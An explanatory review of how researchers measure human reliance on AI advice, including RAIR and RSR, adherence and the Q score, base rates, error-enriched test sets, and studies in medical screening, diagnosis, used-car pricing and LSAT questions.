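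RAIR and RSR correctly stay the same, but they don't show that behaviour which was just good enough with one AI loses right answers with another. With the weaker AI, one extra point of RSR adds 2.75 right answers per 1,000 questions and one extra point of RAIR adds 2.25. With the stronger AI, a point of RSR adds 0.77 and a point of RAIR adds 3.87, so a designer would gain about five times as much from raising RAIR by a point as from raising RSR by a point.

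For this person, the steps in the table reduce to one line:

final accuracy = 0.385 + 0.3405 × AI accuracy

Only about a third of any improvement in the AI carries over to the final decisions. The person assisted by the AI does better than either the person or the AI alone only when the AI's accuracy is between about 48% and 58%.

People using a decision aid can also be less accurate than either they or the aid would be alone. *When Should a Decision Maker Ignore the Advice of a Decision Aid?* (2013) describes a decision maker who is right 60% of the time alone, consults an aid that is right 70% of the time and ends up at 55%. If their choice between the aid's answer and their own had been unrelated to which was right, their accuracy would have been between 60% and 70%. To reach 55%, they must have chosen the worse answer more often than they would have by chance.

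### How common the outcome is

In yes-or-no screening, the chance that advice is right also depends on whether the advice is yes or no. In *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI*, von Felten, Schöning and colleagues (2025) repeat a well-known example in which 1% of women have cancer, and mammograms detect 80% of cancers and correctly clear 90% of healthy women. Out of 1,000 women, eight of the ten with cancer test positive, as do 99 of the 990 healthy women. Only 8 of the 107 positive results, or about 7%, are right.

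Suppose an AI gave this advice. It would be right about 90% of the time overall, but only 7% of the time when it reported cancer and 99.8% of the time when it did not. If half the women had cancer instead, its overall accuracy would be 85%, and its positive results would be right 89% of the time. A positive result therefore calls for a very different response in the two groups, even though overall accuracy is similar. Someone could have a perfectly calibrated belief about the AI's overall accuracy and still be wrong to accept its positive results.

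Base rate neglect is the tendency to give too little weight to how common something is. Physicians show it too, for example when they mistake a test's sensitivity (the share of sick people it detects) for the chance that a patient with a positive result is sick.

### Two models for colds, influenza and dengue

An AI trained on an unrepresentative set of patients can also misestimate how common diseases are. Von Felten and colleagues tested how people respond to such a model. They generated artificial patients from symptoms listed on four medical websites and chose ten symptoms that do not clearly separate the common cold, influenza and dengue fever. They trained one model on equal numbers of cases of each disease. For the other, they removed 95% of the cold and influenza cases, so that about 90% of the training data was dengue.

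The skewed model looked better on its own training data, with an accuracy of 95.0% against 82.8% for the balanced model, because a model can score about 90% on such data by always predicting dengue. On a shared test set, the skewed model's accuracy was 73.2% and the balanced model's was 81.9%.

The 46 participants lived in the United Kingdom and mostly had little medical knowledge. They read that the cold is the most common human disease, that influenza is common, and that dengue is very rare, with only six locally acquired cases reported in Europe. Each participant then judged 60 patients with each model, in a sequential protocol and with the models in random order. Nobody told the participants that the training data was skewed. As in the hotel-review experiment, the researchers chose cases so that the base rate of correct advice was exactly half for each model. The models differed in the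 mix of diseases and the kind of mistakes.

| | Balanced model | Dengue-heavy model |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on the shared test set | 81.9% | 73.2% |
| Accuracy of the advice shown | 50% | 50% |
| Average RAIR (standard deviation) | 0.55 (0.33) | 0.12 (0.10) |
| Average RSR (standard deviation) | 0.58 (0.34) | 0.75 (0.32) |
| Sum | 1.13 | 0.87 |

Both differences were statistically significant (p < .001 for RAIR and p = .011 for RSR). RAIR and RSR changed a great deal here even though the accuracy of the advice stayed fixed, whereas in the worked table they stayed fixed while the AI's accuracy changed. A designer therefore cannot assume that rates measured with one model will hold for another that makes different mistakes.

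Von Felten and colleagues suggest that people noticed the dengue-heavy model's bias and stopped relying on it. That would explain the low RAIR but not the sum of the two rates. People who ignored the model would be on the chance line, with a sum of 1. People who realized that it overdiagnosed dengue and discounted only that advice should have scored above 1. These participants scored 0.87, because they abandoned 25% of their right answers when the advice was wrong but accepted only 12% of its corrections. However, with three possible diseases, a person can abandon a right answer without adopting the AI's, so part of the 25% may not be reliance.

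The experiment's scoring may explain part of the low RAIR. Participants had read that dengue was very rare, yet the balanced set contained the three diseases in equal proportions and the other set had an even higher proportion of dengue cases. Someone who took the instructions seriously would diagnose a cold or influenza in unclear cases and reject advice to diagnose dengue. With symptoms this vague, that would usually be right in a European clinic, but it counted as under-reliance in the experiment whenever the artificial patient had dengue. People who correctly use an outcome's base rate can therefore get a lower RAIR if the test set has a different rate.

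The paper also sorts participants into four types, using 0.33 as the chance level on each rate because there were three diseases. With the dengue-heavy model, 39 of the 46 participants were "self-reliant" and none were "collaborative", meaning above 0.33 on both rates. With the balanced model, seven were self-reliant, 20 were collaborative and 11 were "AI-reliant". The counts for the four types add up to only 45 people for the dengue-heavy model and 38 for the balanced one, and the paper does not explain the gaps. The cut-off has the same weakness as the 50% standard for hotel reviews, because someone with a RAIR and an RSR both at 0.40 would count as collaborative despite being well below the chance line.

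### First decisions that drift toward the AI

Von Felten and colleagues tracked which diseases people chose before and after the advice, and compared the odds of choosing dengue with the odds of choosing a cold. They did not report RAIR and RSR over the course of the trials.

Advice from the balanced model cut the odds of choosing dengue by about a fifth (an odds ratio of 0.79), while advice from the dengue-heavy model raised them by more than half (0.79 × 2.00 = 1.58). Participants' first decisions, made before they saw any advice, also changed as the trials went on. Those using the balanced model became less likely to choose dengue (0.90), while those using the dengue-heavy model became more likely to (0.90 × 1.23 = 1.11). Participants seem to have learned their model's tendency and applied it to new patients on their own.

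Drift in participants' first decisions is a problem for every measure that uses those decisions to show what people would have done without the AI. Suppose a participant would have recognised a cold on the first day but, after fifty patients, diagnoses it as dengue before seeing the model give the same diagnosis. The first decision and the advice now agree, so neither RAIR nor RSR includes the case, even though the AI caused the error. As drift continues, disagreements become rarer and give an increasingly incomplete picture of the AI's influence.

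The evidence for drift is weaker than the evidence for the difference in RAIR. The researchers added the analysis over trials after registering their plan. Their regression also appears to treat each person's 240 decisions as independent, which would make the results look more certain than they are. For the key effect, the table lists a p-value of .003 beside a test statistic of 2.44, which would normally correspond to a p-value of about .015. The paper does not state the unit of its trial variable, which makes the speed of the drift harder to judge than its direction.

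The sample was also small, and every participant used both models, so habits from one could have carried over to the other. The patients were artificial, and professionals who know the diseases might resist the drift better. The introduction says that balanced data can improve people's reliance over time, but without RAIR and RSR over trials, the experiment shows only that participants got better at choosing diseases.

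*Warning people about the risk of AI error* reports that a general message about possible mistakes reduced how much of an AI's bias people took on.

### Too few mistakes to measure

Von Felten and colleagues needed 120 patients per participant because RAIR and RSR leave out so many cases. With half the advice wrong, a participant who was right half the time would have about 15 cases per model for calculating each rate, compared with about four in the hotel-review experiment.

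RSR is much harder to measure when the AI is accurate, because it can only be calculated from cases where the person is right and the system is wrong. Schemmer and colleagues mention an example from automation research in which the system is 99% reliable and the person is right 50% of the time. If their errors are independent, such cases occur once in 200. Over 60 cases, about 74% of participants would see none and would have no RSR. Most of the others would see exactly one, so their RSR would be either 0% or 100%.

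The rule for filling in missing rates could then determine the result. Suppose the true RSR is 70%. Setting each missing RSR to 50%, as Casolin and colleagues do, would give an average of about 55%. Berger and colleagues set the rate of accepting advice to zero when everyone in the group without AI already agreed with the AI. Applying that rule to missing individual rates would make each missing RSR 100% and give an average of about 92%. Filling the gaps with the group average would give 70%, but that average would come from only a quarter of the participants.

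More data helps, but the amount needed grows quickly as cases in which only the person was right become rarer. Estimating an RSR of about 70% to within ten percentage points takes about 81 such cases. For the person in the worked table, that means about 300 decisions with the 50% AI and about 1,050 with the 86% AI. In the example with the 99% reliable system, it means about 16,200. These numbers are optimistic, because several decisions by one person, or about one patient, provide less information than the same number of independent decisions.

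The same problem affects small medical experiments. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms*, nine readers examined 20 brain scans with and without AI. When the AI wrongly marked an aneurysm, inexperienced readers rated the scan as unremarkable in 7 of 30 readings, down from 19 of 30 without AI. Very experienced readers did so in 19 of 30 readings in both conditions. The drop among inexperienced readers is large enough to stand out, but the lack of change among very experienced readers is much less informative, because with 30 readings per condition the true change could plausibly have been more than 20 percentage points in either direction.

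RAIR can also have too few cases to measure if the people are very accurate. An expert who is right 98% of the time rarely needs a correction, so an experiment with experts may provide little evidence of whether they would accept one.

### Test sets with extra errors

Researchers usually deal with rare AI mistakes by adding more of them. This gives them enough cases to estimate each rate, but it also changes how people experience the AI.

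*Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in diagnosis, discusses two experiments. In one, Dratsch and colleagues gave 27 radiologists 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish the system's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the figure fell from 82.3% to 45.5%. In the other experiment, ten British breast-screening readers examined 60 mammograms from a set that the researchers had enriched with errors. On cancers that the AI missed, the readers' median sensitivity was 71% without AI and 39% with it.

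Sánchez accepts both as evidence that wrong advice can mislead radiologists, but not as estimates of how much harm it does in practice, since an AI in clinical use would be wrong much less often than 12 times in 40. If an AI missed one cancer in ten, and readers' sensitivity on those cancers fell by 32 points, they would lose about three detections per 100 cancers. They might gain more than that when the AI pointed out cancers they would otherwise miss. An experiment in which the AI was wrong in most cases would show the loss and almost none of the gain.

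That calculation assumes people would respond to each mistake the same way if mistakes were rare, but they may not. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), participants supervised an AI agent and had to notice defects that it did not report. They fixed 12 of 24 defects that came directly after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when the agent completed one task correctly in between. The numbers are small, but they suggest that seeing a mistake makes people more careful only briefly. A test set with frequent errors could therefore keep people more alert than ordinary use would, and so overstate how well they catch wrong advice.

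In visual search, people miss a much larger share of targets when targets are rare, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. According to *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, it also affects trained radiologists and airport screeners and is hard to remove. In cancer screening and baggage checks, the real rate of targets is well below 1%, according to Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026) in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*. In one experiment in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026), individuals missed more than half the targets when 10% of items were targets. Combining more people's judgments did not reduce the miss rate, because most people were making the same mistake.

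If people miss wrong advice more often when it is rare, as they do with targets in visual search, RSR would be lower in real use than in an experiment where half the advice is wrong. RAIR might be higher, because people who see few mistakes have less reason to doubt the AI. The visual-search experiments alone don't establish either prediction, since checking advice is a different task, but both are reasons not to assume that rates measured in a test with many errors will hold in a clinic.

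Adding patients with a disease also changes how people judge cases, even without AI. Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand (2024), in *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, took 758 mammograms from ordinary Swedish screening, half of them from women with cancer. Three radiologists, who did not know the proportion of cancers, read them without AI and, six weeks later, with it. In the table, specificity is the share of healthy women the readers correctly cleared. The last column applies this rate to an ordinary screening population in which 0.6% of women have cancer.

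| Who read the mammograms | Sensitivity | Specificity | Healthy women recalled per 1,000 screened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original screening radiologists | 61% | 98% | 16 |
| Study radiologists without AI | 81% | 67% | 325 |
| Study radiologists with AI | 75% | 86% | 139 |
| AI alone | 69% | 96% | 39 |

Al-Bazzaz and colleagues think that the study radiologists gradually realised how many cancers there were and became more willing to report one. The original radiologists were different people who also knew about symptoms and earlier biopsies, which may explain some of the difference.

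In the experiment, AI lowered readers' sensitivity and raised their specificity, but it would probably not have the same effect in ordinary screening. The experiment used a threshold for flagging mammograms that an earlier study had chosen to match the average radiologist's specificity in ordinary screening. Al-Bazzaz and colleagues conclude that the AI pulled readers toward its own balance of sensitivity and specificity. Unlike the experiment's readers, the original radiologists had lower sensitivity than the AI and slightly higher specificity, so the same pull would have led them to find more cancers and raise a few more false alarms. The results of MASAI, a Swedish trial that randomly assigned about 106,000 women to screening with or without AI support, are closer to that pattern than to the results of the enriched experiment. Sánchez reports that sensitivity was 80.5% with AI and 73.8%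 without, and that specificity was 98.5% in both groups.

Reweighting a study's results can correct for an unusually high share of cancers, but not for how that share affected the readers' behaviour. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* (Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues, 2026), radiologists reviewed first readings by an AI or by another radiologist. Of the 220 women in the study, 85 had cancer. To approximate ordinary screening, the researchers gave results from healthy breasts more weight than results from breasts with cancer, so that cancers made up 0.6% of the weighted total. The estimated recall rate was 20.8% when the AI read first and 16.8% when a radiologist did. In an early analysis of MASAI, the actual recall rates were 2.2% with AI and 2.0% without. The two studies used different procedures and systems, but a gap this large suggests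 that the weights could not undo the effect of reading so many cancer cases.

A safer approach is to use a test enriched with errors to find out whether people can catch mistakes, and ordinary cases to find out how often that ability matters. *Error Detection in Emergency Radiology Reports Using a Large Language Model* used both kinds of test for an AI that checks radiologists' written reports. In the first, which the paper describes as a stress test, AI models and human readers checked a set of reports containing 127 inserted errors. In the second, the AI checked 800 consecutive real reports, of which 14.6% contained an error, and only 56.5% of its alerts were correct.

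## Advice shown from the start and the link between adherence and accuracy

Many decision aids show their advice together with the case, which leaves no record of what the person would have decided alone. RAIR and RSR can't be calculated without that record. In *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025) work out how much researchers can learn without it in yes-or-no tasks. They start from how often the AI is right, how often people follow its advice (adherence), and how often the final decision is right. Their framework explains why the same adherence can produce very different results. It also includes a score for the quality of reliance, but this score is harder to compare across AIs than they claim.

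### Seven right answers out of ten

In the paper's main example, an AI advises on ten cases and is right about seven. A person follows the advice on seven cases and overrides it on three. With only two possible answers, overriding wrong advice always gives the right one, so final accuracy depends on which three cases the person overrides.

| Wrong advice overridden | Right advice overridden | Right advice followed | Final accuracy |
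|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 7 | 100% |
| 2 | 1 | 6 | 80% |
| 1 | 2 | 5 | 60% |
| 0 | 3 | 4 | 40% |

Accuracy changes in steps of 20 points because each misplaced override results in two wrong decisions, one where the person rejected right advice and one where they followed wrong advice instead.

Schoeffer and colleagues extend this to any AI accuracy *p* and any adherence *A*. Their formula for the attainable accuracy has three cases, but it reduces to two lines:

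lowest possible accuracy = |*A* + *p* − 1|

highest possible accuracy = 1 − |*A* − *p*|

*An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) had used the same reasoning for an AI that is right two-thirds of the time. If people follow two-thirds of its advice, their accuracy can be anywhere from 33.3% to 100%. (That paper gives the range at 90% adherence as 43.3% to 77.7%, but it should be 56.7% to 76.7%.)

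Someone who cannot tell right advice from wrong follows the same share of both, so their expected accuracy is:

*A* × *p* + (1 − *A*) × (1 − *p*)

In the ten-case example, this person would on average follow 4.9 pieces of right advice and override 0.9 pieces of wrong advice, for an accuracy of 58%. The next table shows these figures for the same AI at other levels of adherence.

| Adherence | Lowest possible accuracy | Accuracy with no discrimination | Highest possible accuracy |
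|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| 20% | 10% | 38% | 50% |
| 40% | 10% | 46% | 70% |
| 50% | 20% | 50% | 80% |
| 70% | 40% | 58% | 100% |
| 90% | 60% | 66% | 80% |
| 100% | 70% | 70% | 70% |

People can beat this AI, which is right 70% of the time, only if they follow more than 40% of its advice. In general, if *p* is the AI's accuracy, adherence has to exceed 2*p* − 1. With an AI that is right 90% of the time, anyone who follows less than 80% of its advice is certain to do worse than the AI alone. Schoeffer and colleagues call beating the AI "complementarity", whether or not people also do better than they would unaided.

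People who can't tell the AI's correct advice from its mistakes can still beat it by luck. In the example of ten cases, someone who picked three overrides at random would beat the AI 18.3% of the time. With 100 cases, an AI that is right in 60 of them and an adherence of 95%, the probability is about 31%, because a person makes five overrides and only three need to be correct. A small experiment in which people beat the AI is therefore weak evidence that they can recognise its mistakes.

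The framework can also distinguish between changes that produce the same accuracy. Schoeffer and colleagues imagine people who follow half of this AI's advice at random and are right 50% of the time. Two explanations each raise their accuracy to 60%. With the first, they follow 30% of the advice, all of it correct. With the second, they follow 90%, and the 10% they override is all correct. People given the first explanation need to accept more advice, while those given the second need to get better at choosing what to override.

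### Over-reliance as adherence above the AI's accuracy

Schoeffer and colleagues define over-reliance as adherence above the AI's accuracy, and under-reliance as adherence below it. If seven of ten pieces of advice are correct, someone who follows eight must have followed at least one that was wrong, and someone who follows six must have rejected at least one that was right.

This definition applies to overall rates and is of little use for judging single decisions. The person who follows seven pieces of advice and has 40% accuracy neither over-relies nor under-relies by this standard, despite accepting every piece of wrong advice.

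*Neither Replacement nor Panacea* (2026), a paper on decision support in industry, lists this definition with two others. Under the second, people over-rely if they accept wrong advice more often than right advice, which would make them less accurate than expected if they couldn't tell the two apart. Under the third, they over-rely if wrong advice replaces a right first answer more often than right advice corrects a wrong one. This is the same as RAIR and RSR adding up to less than 1, and researchers can check it only if people answer once before seeing the advice.

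Schoeffer and colleagues also describe adherence equal to the AI's accuracy as optimal. It is the only level that allows 100% accuracy, but it is best only for people who can perfectly tell correct advice from incorrect advice. If the AI is 70% accurate, someone who cannot tell them apart at all improves from 58% to 70% accuracy by raising their adherence from 70% to 100%, although this counts as over-reliance under the definition. A designer who lowered that person's adherence to match the AI's accuracy would make their decisions worse.

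### The quality score and its chance level

To measure how well people choose which advice to follow, Schoeffer and colleagues propose a score called Q. It places final accuracy within the range that is possible at a given adherence:

Q = (final accuracy − lowest possible accuracy) ÷ (highest possible accuracy − lowest possible accuracy)

For a given amount of advice followed, a Q of 1 means that people did as well as possible, and a Q of 0 means that they did as badly as possible. People with a perfect score can still make poor decisions. For example, the imagined group that follows only 30% of the advice has a Q of 1, but its accuracy is 10 points below the AI's.

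It would be natural to assume that a person with no discrimination scores 0.5. In the example of ten cases, however, this person's accuracy is 58% in a range from 40% to 100%, so Q is 18 ÷ 60, or 0.3. Some algebra shows why. Q equals a different proportion depending on how much advice people follow, and each proportion has its own chance level:

| Adherence | What Q equals | Q with no discrimination |
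|---|---|---|
| Up to 1 − *p* | Share of followed advice that was right | *p* |
| From 1 − *p* to *p* | Share of wrong advice that the person overrode | 1 − *A* |
| Above *p* | Share of overrides that were of wrong advice | 1 − *p* |

For an AI that is right 70% of the time, the chance level for Q is 0.7 at 20% adherence, 0.5 at 50% adherence and 0.3 at 70% or above. Two people with a Q of 0.4 could therefore be judging advice worse than chance in one case and better in the other, depending on how often each follows it.

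Schoeffer and colleagues say that the AI's accuracy does not influence Q, so researchers can use it to compare studies with different AIs. But the AI's accuracy is part of the formula, and it also affects the chance level. Consider a person who follows 90% of right advice and 70% of wrong advice, whichever AI they use:

| AI accuracy | Adherence | Final accuracy | Q | Q with no discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
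| 60% | 82% | 66% | 0.67 | 0.40 |
| 70% | 84% | 72% | 0.56 | 0.30 |
| 80% | 86% | 78% | 0.43 | 0.20 |
| 90% | 88% | 84% | 0.30 | 0.12 |

This person's Q falls by more than half as the AI improves, although they respond to right and wrong advice exactly as before. Subtracting the chance level only partly helps, since the difference still shrinks from 0.27 to 0.18. Schoeffer and colleagues acknowledge that their diagrams cannot easily compare studies with different AI accuracies, and the same caution should apply to the score.

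Researchers can make a better comparison from the same three figures by reporting the share of right advice that people followed and the share of wrong advice that they overrode. Right advice that people followed, as a share of all cases, is (final accuracy + *A* + *p* − 1) ÷ 2, and the other outcomes follow by subtraction. Like RAIR and RSR, the two rates add up to 1 for anyone who can't tell right advice from wrong. For the person in the table, they add up to 1.20 with every AI.

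### Three studies reanalysed

Schoeffer and colleagues apply their framework to three earlier studies. The first is *Understanding the Effect of Out-of-distribution Examples and Interactive Explanations* (2021), by Liu, Lai and Tan. Online participants saw seven facts about a defendant and predicted whether the defendant would violate the terms of pretrial release, for example by missing a court date. The AI's prediction appeared alongside these facts. Some participants also saw colours marking how each fact affected the prediction, while others could change the facts and see how the prediction changed. The reanalysis covers only defendants aged 25 or over, the age group the AI was trained on.

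In the second study, participants read 14 short online biographies and decided whether each person was a professor or a teacher. They received advice that was right for 8 of the 14. Some participants saw job-relevant words highlighted, some saw words associated with gender highlighted, and the rest saw no highlighting.

The table adds the chance levels, and the sum of the two rates, to the figures from the reanalysis.

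| Task and explanation | Adherence | Final accuracy | Accuracy with no discrimination | Q | Q with no discrimination | Sum of the two rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrial release (AI 67.4% accurate), fixed colours | 85.9% | 61.5% | 62.5% | 0.29 | 0.33 | 0.98 |
| Pretrial release, interactive | 87.9% | 60.7% | 63.2% | 0.22 | 0.33 | 0.94 |
| Biographies (AI 57.1% accurate), none | 59.6% | 59.5% | 51.4% | 0.53 | 0.43 | 1.17 |
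| Biographies, job-related words | 61.0% | 56.9% | 51.6% | 0.50 | 0.43 | 1.11 |
| Biographies, gendered words | 56.5% | 58.0% | 50.9% | 0.52 | 0.44 | 1.14 |

Schoeffer and colleagues conclude that reliance was much better in the biography study. They are right that it was better, but about 0.10 of the gap in Q, between a third and a half of the total, comes from the difference in chance levels.

Reliance in the pretrial study has been described as similar to random guessing because participants overrode more right advice than wrong. That alone proves little, since when an AI is right about two-thirds of the time, random overrides will also hit right advice about twice as often as wrong advice. But both groups did somewhat worse than random overriding would. Participants with interactive explanations, for example, overrode about 14% of the right advice and only 8% of the wrong advice. People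 and the AI were judging from the same seven facts, so a misleading record may have led both to the same mistake.

The AI was more accurate than the participants, but its advice barely improved their accuracy. People who worked alone on this task were right 60.9% of the time, about as often as those who followed the AI in more than 85% of cases.

Schoeffer and colleagues note that, for the biographies, highlighting gendered words brought adherence closest to the AI's accuracy. But final accuracy was 1.5 points lower than without highlighting, which is another reason to doubt that matching adherence to the AI's accuracy is a useful target in itself.

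### Inferring reliance without a first decision

Participants in the biography study scored five to eight points above the accuracy expected if they had followed correct and incorrect advice equally often. They may have been good at judging the AI's advice, or they may have already known something about professors and teachers.

Suppose a person never looks at the advice and is right 60% of the time, while the AI is right 70% of the time and makes unrelated errors. The person's answers will match right advice 60% of the time and wrong advice 40% of the time. Their adherence appears to be 54%, and their accuracy is 60%, well above the 51.6% expected at that adherence from someone who follows right and wrong advice equally often. Their Q is 0.60, against a chance level of 0.46. Under the framework, this person would appear to judge the AI well, although they ignored its advice.

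RAIR and RSR avoid this confusion because they are calculated from what people decide before they see the advice. Tejeda and colleagues instead estimated what people would have decided without it. They asked 60 people to sort distorted photographs of everyday things, such as cats, clocks and trucks, into 16 categories. Each person saw 192 images with an AI's suggestions and 64 without. Different people saw different images without help, so the unaided answers provided information about both the people and the images.

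From those answers, the model estimates each person's ability and each image's difficulty. It also estimates a weight for each image, which reflects how strongly success on that image depends on ability:

log-odds of a right answer alone = weight × ability − difficulty

Let *h* be the resulting probability that a particular person would have been right about a particular image alone, and *s* the probability that they switch to the AI's answer when it differs from their own. If the AI is right, the person can end up right by knowing the answer or by switching to it:

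probability of a right final answer = *h* + (1 − *h*) × *s*

Suppose people would be right about a set of images 40% of the time alone and are right 70% of the time when they see correct advice. Then *s* is 0.30 ÷ 0.60, or 50%. A similar equation covers wrong advice. The full model estimates separate switching rates for three levels of the person's confidence, four levels of the AI's confidence and three AIs of different accuracy. It also has to infer how confident the person would have been alone.

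Tejeda and colleagues checked the results against a second group of 75 people, who used a sequential protocol, which showed how often they switched. The inferred and observed rates showed the same broad patterns. People switched more often when they were unsure, when the AI was confident, and when the AI was more accurate overall. Their strategies produced higher accuracy than at least 87% of randomly generated strategies for each AI.

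The method still needs some unaided decisions, but these can come from different cases than the ones on which a person receives advice. It assumes that people effectively form their own answer before they consider the AI's and never abandon an answer the AI shares. If the advice changes how someone looks at an image, the model will probably count that as switching. The model also somewhat underestimated how much the AI improved accuracy.

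The task was also favourable because participants already knew what cats and trucks look like and learned the right answer after every image, which helped them work out when the AI was reliable. Marques Mourato and Boidot (2026), in *Probabilistic modeling of JAS behavior*, say that the way the model represents reliance needs refining to explain some unexpected results. They tested simpler models on the same data and on data from sonar analysts, who looked for mines with advice from two people and an AI.

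This image experiment is the third study in the reanalysis by Schoeffer and colleagues. They report that the sequential protocol brought adherence closer to the AI's accuracy but made the quality of reliance worse. The evidence for a difference is weak. Final accuracy with the three AIs was 57%, 62% and 68% in the concurrent protocol and 56%, 61% and 65% in the sequential one. Tejeda and colleagues found no statistical evidence that the protocols differed. Schoeffer and colleagues also could not calculate Q for this task, because a person choosing among 16 categories can override wrong advice and still be wrong.

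### How a pooled score rises without better judgment

Some researchers add up the decisions that follow right advice and those that override wrong advice, and call the total "appropriate reliance" or "appropriate trust". In a yes-or-no task, this score is the same as final accuracy, as the pretrial-release paper points out.

The pooled score can rise when people merely follow more advice. Suppose adherence rises by *d* percentage points for right and wrong advice alike. A share *p* of the extra advice that people follow is right and gains them a right decision. The rest is wrong and costs them one. The change in accuracy is therefore:

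*p* × *d* − (1 − *p*) × *d* = (2*p* − 1) × *d*

A ten-point rise in adherence adds eight points of accuracy if the AI is right 90% of the time, five if it is right 75% of the time and two if it is right 60% of the time. If the AI is right only 40% of the time, accuracy falls by two points. Accuracy does not change if the AI is right exactly half the time, as it was in the hotel-review experiment.

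Raees and Papangelis make the same objection in general terms. People who accept all of an accurate AI's advice can perform well, but they are only complying with it.

Replacing accuracy with another combined score does not necessarily help. Schoeffer and colleagues suggest the F1 score, which combines the share of followed advice that was correct with the share of correct advice that people followed. If an AI is right 70% of the time, someone who cannot tell its good advice from its bad can raise their F1 score from 70% to 82% by following all of its advice instead of 70% of it.

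### An experiment with used-car prices

*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* gives a clear example of a pooled score that rises in this way. The experiment's 240 participants lived in Germany or Austria and had some experience of buying or evaluating used cars, but none were professional dealers or appraisers. Each looked at 16 real online listings with photographs and technical details and decided whether the asking price was reasonable or too high. Three car experts had set the right answers. Participants received fixed pay and no feedback on their decisions.

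The advice came from GPT-5.1, a model from OpenAI. It judged each car three times, once from the photographs, once from the technical details and once from both together. Every participant saw the combined verdict from the start, and half also saw the two separate verdicts. Half the people in each of these two conditions also saw written explanations for the verdicts they were shown, which made four groups of 60 people.

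The researchers chose listings so that the combined verdict was right 75% of the time, both for cars on which the separate verdicts agreed and for those on which they disagreed. Agreement between the separate verdicts therefore did not indicate whether the advice was right.

| What participants saw | Adherence | Right advice followed | Wrong advice overridden | Sum of the two rates | Pooled score |
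|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Combined verdict | 64.9% | 67.8% | 43.8% | 1.12 | 61.8% |
| Combined and separate verdicts | 70.0% | 72.1% | 36.3% | 1.08 | 63.1% |
| Combined verdict, explained | 68.9% | 71.8% | 40.0% | 1.12 | 63.9% |
| Combined and separate verdicts, all explained | 74.2% | 77.4% | 35.4% | 1.13 | 66.9% |

From the first group to the last, people mainly became more willing to follow the AI. The pooled score rose by 5.1 points, while the sum of the two rates hardly changed. Q would have fallen from 0.44 to 0.35, because at these levels of adherence it equals the share of wrong advice that people overrode. A researcher would therefore report that the richest display improved reliance if they used the pooled score, but made it worse if they used Q.

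Since the AI was right 75% of the time, a uniform rise in adherence should improve accuracy by half as much. The predictions come close to the observed changes:

| Addition to the display | Rise in adherence (points) | Predicted rise in pooled score | Observed rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation of the combined verdict | 4.0 | 2.0 | 2.1 |
| Explanations, with separate verdicts already shown | 4.2 | 2.1 | 3.8 |
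| Separate verdicts, without explanations | 5.1 | 2.6 | 1.4 |
| Separate verdicts, with explanations | 5.3 | 2.7 | 3.0 |
| Both additions together | 9.3 | 4.6 | 5.1 |

The largest mismatch is 1.7 points, for explanations added to separate verdicts. With 60 people in each group, chance could easily produce a difference of that size.

The researchers registered four hypotheses before the experiment. They expected separate verdicts and explanations each to raise the pooled score. They also expected separate verdicts to help more with explanations and when the two verdicts disagreed. Only the prediction that explanations would raise the score passed its test (one-sided p = .025). The effect of separate verdicts averaged 2.2 points and was not significant (p = .074), and there was no reliable evidence for the other two predictions.

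Separate verdicts did change what people did. Participants who saw them followed right advice more often (74.7% against 69.8%) and overrode wrong advice less often (35.8% against 41.9%), and both differences were statistically significant. The whole change came from cars on which the photographs and technical details led to the same verdict:

| Separate verdicts on the car | Behaviour | Separate verdicts hidden | Separate verdicts shown |
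|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed | Followed right advice | 70.8% | 80.0% |
| Agreed | Overrode wrong advice | 37.5% | 25.0% |
| Disagreed | Followed right advice | 68.8% | 69.4% |
| Disagreed | Overrode wrong advice | 46.2% | 46.7% |

People apparently took agreement as confirmation, although both verdicts came from the same model and could share its mistakes. On those cars, adherence rose by about ten points and the pooled score by 3.8. A uniform rise in adherence would have added about five points to the score, so people may even have become slightly worse at judging the advice.

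The case against explanations is weaker. Explanations raised the share of right advice that people followed by a statistically significant 4.7 points, while the small fall in overrides of wrong advice was not significant. Each participant saw only four pieces of wrong advice, so the experiment could have missed a modest benefit. The confidence interval includes a rise in overrides of wrong advice from 40% to about 44% with explanations.

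Whether the higher pooled score is an improvement depends on why a person makes the final decision. It is an improvement if the aim is to price as many cars correctly as possible, though following all the advice would have done better still, with 75% correct. But if the person is there to catch the AI's mistakes, the richest display made things worse, because people accepted about 65% of the wrong advice instead of 56%.

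## Law-school test questions and the comparison with an ideal decision-maker

All the measures so far judge a decision by whether the advice turned out to be right. But a person can choose sensibly and be unlucky, and these measures count that as a mistake. An alternative is to compare people with an ideal decision-maker who makes the best use of the same information. When researchers did this for an experiment with questions from the Law School Admission Test (LSAT), they found that people followed the AI somewhat too often, but lost far more by following it on the wrong questions.

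### Good choices with bad results

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) uses the term outcome-graded reliance for the usual approach, which treats reliance as appropriate if the person accepts correct advice and rejects incorrect advice. One of their objections is that nobody can apply this standard until the result is known. A bad outcome also doesn't make a choice wrong, as when a patient goes to the best doctor in the world and is unlucky.

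They also object that identical choices can get opposite grades. Suppose two loan applications are the same in every detail, and an AI predicts that both borrowers will repay. If one repays and the other defaults, a loan officer who followed the advice both times gets one grade of appropriate reliance and one of over-reliance.

Fok and Weld prefer strategy-graded reliance, which treats accepting advice as appropriate if the AI could be expected to do better than the person. For example, someone who is right 60% of the time and unsure about a case should follow an AI that is right 99.999% of the time, and following it is still the right choice even if the AI turns out to be wrong.

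A person's expectations should depend on what they know. Track records show whether the person or the AI is better on average, but to do better than both, the person needs information about the particular case. An experienced photographer, for instance, overrides a camera's automatic exposure in snow. The AI's advice itself can also help. Someone who knows that an AI rarely raises false alarms can check only the cases it clears.

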